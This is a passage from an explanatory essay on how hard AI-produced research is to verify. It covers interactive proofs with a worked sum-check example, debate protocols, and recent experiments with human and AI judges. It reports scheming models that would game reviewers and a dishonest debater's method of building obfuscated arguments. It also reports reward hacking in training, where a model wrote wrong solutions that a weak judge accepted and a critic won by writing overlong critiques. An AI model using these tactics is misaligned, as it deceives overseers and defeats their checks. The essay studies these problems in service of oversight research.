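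Carlsmith thinks empirical work is easier to evaluate and hopes that automating it will help with conceptual work, for instance by giving people better tools for overseeing models. He distinguishes honest failures from scheming, where a model deliberately produces misleading research. Better reviewing standards may be enough for honest failures, but a scheming model would study the reviewers as well as the problem.

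Kirgis and colleagues' study somewhat supports the hopeful view of empirical research. The question about personality traits matters for AI safety, and Africa could tell that the agent's answer was poor. But the faults were fairly obvious to an expert, the agents were open about their limitations, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the review. The study therefore doesn't test Wentworth's main worry about research that seems sound but is flawed.

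Wentworth's objection is strongest for conceptual research. Reviewers can't test the arguments with an experiment, and several of the people best qualified to judge them already disagree, as Wentworth and Christiano do.

### Four reasons why research is hard to check

#### No agreed criterion

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. More reviewers would reduce some of the randomness, but they wouldn't settle how much weight to give originality compared with careful experiments. Even in mathematics, only correctness has a clear standard. Judges can reasonably differ over whether a proof is original because, as Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto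 told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

This also makes single successes easy to misread. If a weak AI-written paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one accepted. An outsider who hears only about that one will greatly overestimate the system.

#### Results that take years to appear

Readers can find a false step in a proof as soon as it is published, but they can tell whether a research direction was worth pursuing only after other people have tried to build on it. The delay is worse in alignment research because some of its claims concern systems that don't exist yet. By the time people find out whether a method keeps such a system honest, they may already depend on it.

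Until later research has tested a paper's claims, developers have to rely on early impressions. They could instead test models on old questions whose outcomes are now known, but the models may have read about those outcomes. Unpublished papers avoid this problem, but they provide only their authors' early judgment.

#### Checks as costly as the work

The two agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment each used roughly $1,000 to $1,250 of model calls, not counting the graphics processors. Judging a paper took days of an expert's time, so the study covers only two papers. The expert's time could easily have cost more than the agent's.

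Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, calls verifying proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive". If a specialist needed three days for each of the 372 groups of results in OpenAI's release, checking them all would take 1,116 working days, or more than four years. The proofs are no harder to check than if people had written them. But three days of checking is short compared with the years a mathematician might have spent on one of these problems, and long compared with a few hours of machine time. Terence Tao has similarly argued that AI has made ideas easy to generate and moved the bottleneck to verifying them.

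Formalization can remove much of the work of checking a mathematical proof, as long as experts only have to read the theorem's statement. But it can't do this for an experiment. A reviewer who suspects that five hand-picked traits are misleading has to rerun the experiment with other traits, which may take as much work as the original.

#### Judges who can be persuaded

Good presentation can sway a person evaluating an argument. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study led by Hackenburg found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a more convincing answer isn't necessarily more reliable.

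This evidence is indirect, because persuading someone to donate is different from persuading a specialist to accept a false lemma. Specialists can look things up, take their time and ask a colleague. The research AI systems produced in 2026 was also often badly written, and it did not fool Africa and Nguyen. But training a model on reviewers' approval gives it the same incentive to exploit the judge as training it on tests or on another model's verdicts, and more time or money for reviewers won't remove it. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second model tries to persuade the judge that the first one is wrong.

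## Debate and interactive proofs: checking with the help of the prover

Debate builds on an older idea from complexity theory, the *interactive proof*. An NP checker reads a certificate and accepts or rejects it. In an interactive proof, the checker can also ask the solver, called the *prover*, questions chosen partly at random and test whether the answers are consistent. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, but even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

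### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a checker can use such questions to confirm a sum with far too many terms to add up. The terms are the values of a polynomial when each variable is 0 or 1. A small example is

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*²*y* + 3*x* + 2*y* + 1,

where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by the prime 101. The four values are 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the sum is 15. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 16.

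1. The checker asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a polynomial in *x*. The right answer is *x*² + 6*x* + 4, but its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 11, which would expose the lie. The prover sends *x*² + 7*x* + 4 instead. Its values are 4 and 12, which add up to 16 as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for *x*. The prover's polynomial gives 174, which leaves 73. The prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) is 73, although it is really 63.
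3. The checker asks for *g*(10, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*. The right answer is *y* + 31, whose values add up to 63. The prover sends 11*y* + 31, whose values are 31 and 42 and add up to 73.
4. The checker picks 7 for *y*. The prover's polynomial gives 108, which leaves 7. The checker works out *g*(10, 7) itself and gets 745, which leaves 38. The two numbers differ, so it rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another about a smaller sum, until the checker can test the claim directly. The prover escapes detection only if the false polynomial agrees with the true one at a randomly chosen number. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two numbers, and two of degree 1 on at most one, so the chance of escaping is at most 3 in 101. With a prime near 2^61 instead of 101, the chance is below one in 10^17. As in Freivalds' check, the prover must not learn the random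 numbers in advance.

The checker saves almost no work with two variables, but with 50 variables it needs only 50 rounds and one evaluation of *g* to check a sum of 2^50 terms.

This is enough to confirm that a 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment, a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate in general. The checker turns each clause "*a* or *b* or *c*" into 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the results. The product is 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for all others, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying assignments. The prover claims that this number is 0. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, and a prime near 2^61, a false claim passes with probability below one in 10^15.

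### What IP = PSPACE requires of the prover

IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, coNP, and questions such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check idea to prove that IP = PSPACE.

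The theorem limits the checker's work but not the prover's. To answer honestly about an unsatisfiable formula, the prover needs sums with up to 2^50 terms, and adding up that many is just about feasible. With 200 variables, no computer could add up the terms one by one. A laptop could check the answers, but nobody knows how to build a prover that reliably supplies them.

### Proofs that a program ran correctly

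In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed an interactive proof for a less powerful prover, such as a company that rents out computing power. The prover runs a computation for a customer and proves the result with a limited amount of extra work. The protocol treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. A sum-check turns the claim about the top layer into a claim about one random combination of the values in the layer below. The prover and checker repeat this step for each layer until they reach the input, which the checker can examine itself.

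The checker's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but barely with the number of operations in each layer. The protocol therefore suits computations with many operations that can run in parallel, such as multiplying large matrices. It saves the checker much less work on a weather simulation with millions of successive steps.

In the 1990s Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali developed proofs that are much shorter than the computation they check, and Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover computes the "random" questions from a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its own earlier messages. Changing a message changes the questions unpredictably, so the prover can't easily prepare for them. The result is a *succinct proof* that anyone can check later. It is sound only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the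 cryptography.

Such proofs are already in wide use, but the overheads can be large. In a student project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran nanoda, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, inside a *zkVM*, a simulated computer that can prove what it has run. These are their results for the theorem that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n*:

| What the recipient gets | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
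|---|---|---|---|
| The Lean proof itself | Not measured | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| A proof that nanoda accepted it | 2 min | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| A compressed version that hides the Lean proof | 16 min | 276 ms | 4 KB |

Checking the compressed proof took about 100 times as long as running Lean, but the proof's size and checking time were nearly the same for all three theorems that Wang and colleagues tried. If this holds for larger theorems, a recipient would save time on any Lean proof that takes more than about 0.3 seconds to check. Producing the compressed proof already took minutes for theorems that Lean checks in milliseconds, though, and would take longer for larger ones.

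For now, the main benefit is that someone can show they have a proof without revealing it. Google did something similar in 2026 to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a type of encryption. Wang and colleagues recount that the program Google used to check the algorithm had bugs, which Trail of Bits exploited to produce a valid proof that it had an even faster algorithm, though it didn't. The proof was valid because the cryptography only showed that the faulty program had run as written.

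A company could likewise prove that its language model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. A customer would then know that the company hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but not whether any medical advice in the answer was sound.

### When the checker needs human judgment

Many tasks are judged partly by what a person would think of the result. Complexity theorists model this person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions.

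The sum-check protocol doesn't work with an arbitrary oracle. In step 4, the checker evaluated *g* at *x* = 10, although *x* was supposed to be 0 or 1. It could do this because it had a formula for *g*, but we have no such formula for human judgment. A lawyer can assess the third or fourth clause of a contract, but not an imaginary clause between them.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can handle every computation that uses an oracle, which here stands for human judgment. They construct a single-prover protocol for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share *ε* of the oracle's answers change. In the version that consults people least, the checker does so roughly 1/*ε* times, or about 20 times if *ε* is 5%, no matter how many judgments the full computation would need.

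The paper's opening example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, isn't robust. In a contract with 1,000 passages, changing the judgment on one passage can change the verdict. The share *ε* is then below 0.1%, and the checker might as well ask about every passage.

### Two provers and one disputed step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second prover. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win.

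Suppose Alice gives the result of a computation with 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and Bob disputes it. Both agree on the input.

1. Alice states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, after 2^39 steps.
2. If Bob thinks this is wrong, the dispute moves to the first half. Otherwise it moves to the second half.
3. They do the same with the midpoint of the disputed half, and continue in this way.
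4. After 40 rounds, a single step is left. They agree on the memory before it and disagree on the memory after it.
5. The judge carries out that one step and declares a winner.

A person who checked one step per second would need about 35,000 years for the whole computation. If Alice's result is wrong, at least one step in her account must be wrong, and Bob can lead the judge to it. But Bob has to know what the memory really contained, so he normally has to run the computation too. The method also requires a deterministic computation, because Alice and Bob can't settle what a simulated coin toss should have given.

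Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. A single prover can handle the same class, but the debate result also holds when the judge is an oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect and finds that very few are enough, even for complex tasks.

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they stress that only experiments can show where this is true. In a first test, a simple program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

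*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that an honest debater can follow with realistic computing power. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, but they require the debaters to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a change to a program, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. Such an argument can be too long for the AI to produce even when its own reasoning was short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

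### Obfuscated arguments

Alice would have much less work if she split the argument into a few large claims and expanded only the one that Bob disputes. This works if Bob can tell which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* how a dishonest debater can prevent an opponent from telling which claim is false.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows one of the two claims is false. But if he could tell which one, and keep doing so as the ranges shrink, he could factor the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up in a range that contains no factor, and the judge will find that Alice is right.

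Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They were more worried by debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an argument of this kind for every question they studied. The debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater assumes this subclaim and repeats the process. After 20 steps, about ten of the assumptions are false, neither side knows which ones, and the debater can easily use them to defend almost anything.

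As with a long simulation, checking a random sample of steps in a long argument will usually miss a single error. A judge could reject every long argument that one error would ruin, but would then reject many correct ones.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only what falls within a class called MA, which is essentially NP with a checker that may also use random numbers. Going beyond NP therefore depends largely on provers that nobody can build.

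### How far prover-estimator debate solves the problem

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

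Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but gives the original claim no chance, because he knows one of the ten is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is only ten percentage points too low. Alice earns very little for pointing this out, so she no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

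This also makes it harder for Alice to win with a correct argument, because Bob can express doubt about many steps at once. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the majority stays the same even if a few studies are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure instability with a number *ρ*, which is 4 in this example. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100.

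An honest estimator can win on average against false claims even when the argument is unstable. The protocol gives up completeness to preserve soundness, so a true claim will lose if its only known arguments are unstable. This rules out most long mathematical proofs and probably many of the arguments Barnes and Christiano had in mind. Prover-estimator debate is better suited to conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence.

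The guarantee has other limits:

- It applies on average over many questions, not to each question.
- The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. For ten subclaims this is about a billion, so the bound is useful only when Alice makes very few at a time.
- It assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected.

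#### A simpler protocol for the same problems

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the first of these limits. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim to examine further.

For example, suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support some conclusion. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. But if Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. He can instead object that the majority is too narrow and win immediately.

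If each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims, and so on for three levels, the argument has almost a million claims at the bottom. Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false one in each debate, so repeating the debate about 190 times catches a lie 95% of the time. This holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box. To handle fragile arguments, researchers would have to make assumptions about how people judge, such as which errors they tend to make.

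A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose truthful evidence that leads the judge to that verdict but also shapes how the judge thinks about other matters.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

The usual baseline in experiments is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and AI judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That requirement puts consultancy at a disadvantage. In some of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped partly by giving the judge more information.

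#### People and weaker models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people as judges for five experiments. Each judge chose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. In the basic debate experiment, the judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

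| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people in debate and for GPT-5.2, and the loss for Gemma, are statistically significant. The human result is encouraging but modest. People who read a debate gained 16 percentage points but finished nine points ahead of those who had a consultant, because they had started lower. Their final accuracy was still only 58%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%.

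The AI judges are hard to compare with people because most of them could already answer most of the questions. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to start from a true or a false belief about the subject, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to the other three leading models. The study's title is too sweeping, because debate helped some weaker models under these conditions.

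*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Its experiments used programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the first model defended its own solution without a critic, so it never had to argue for a solution it hadn't proposed.

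Debate raised the judge's score, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. It had no measurable effect on the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

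Rounds of argument beyond a single critique added nothing measurable, so the successful version of debate is very similar to Leike's proposal of giving the reviewer an assistant. The explanation is based on only five pairs of models, so it needs more testing, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that it holds for tasks without a clear right answer.

#### Training with debate

These experiments use debate to judge answers from finished models, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticize them, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which side won. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. In the runs with this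 judge, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a model by rewarding correct answers directly.

| What determined the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. More importantly, debate kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train too long.

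The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it learned to write longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, but they acknowledge that the limit can keep an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake.
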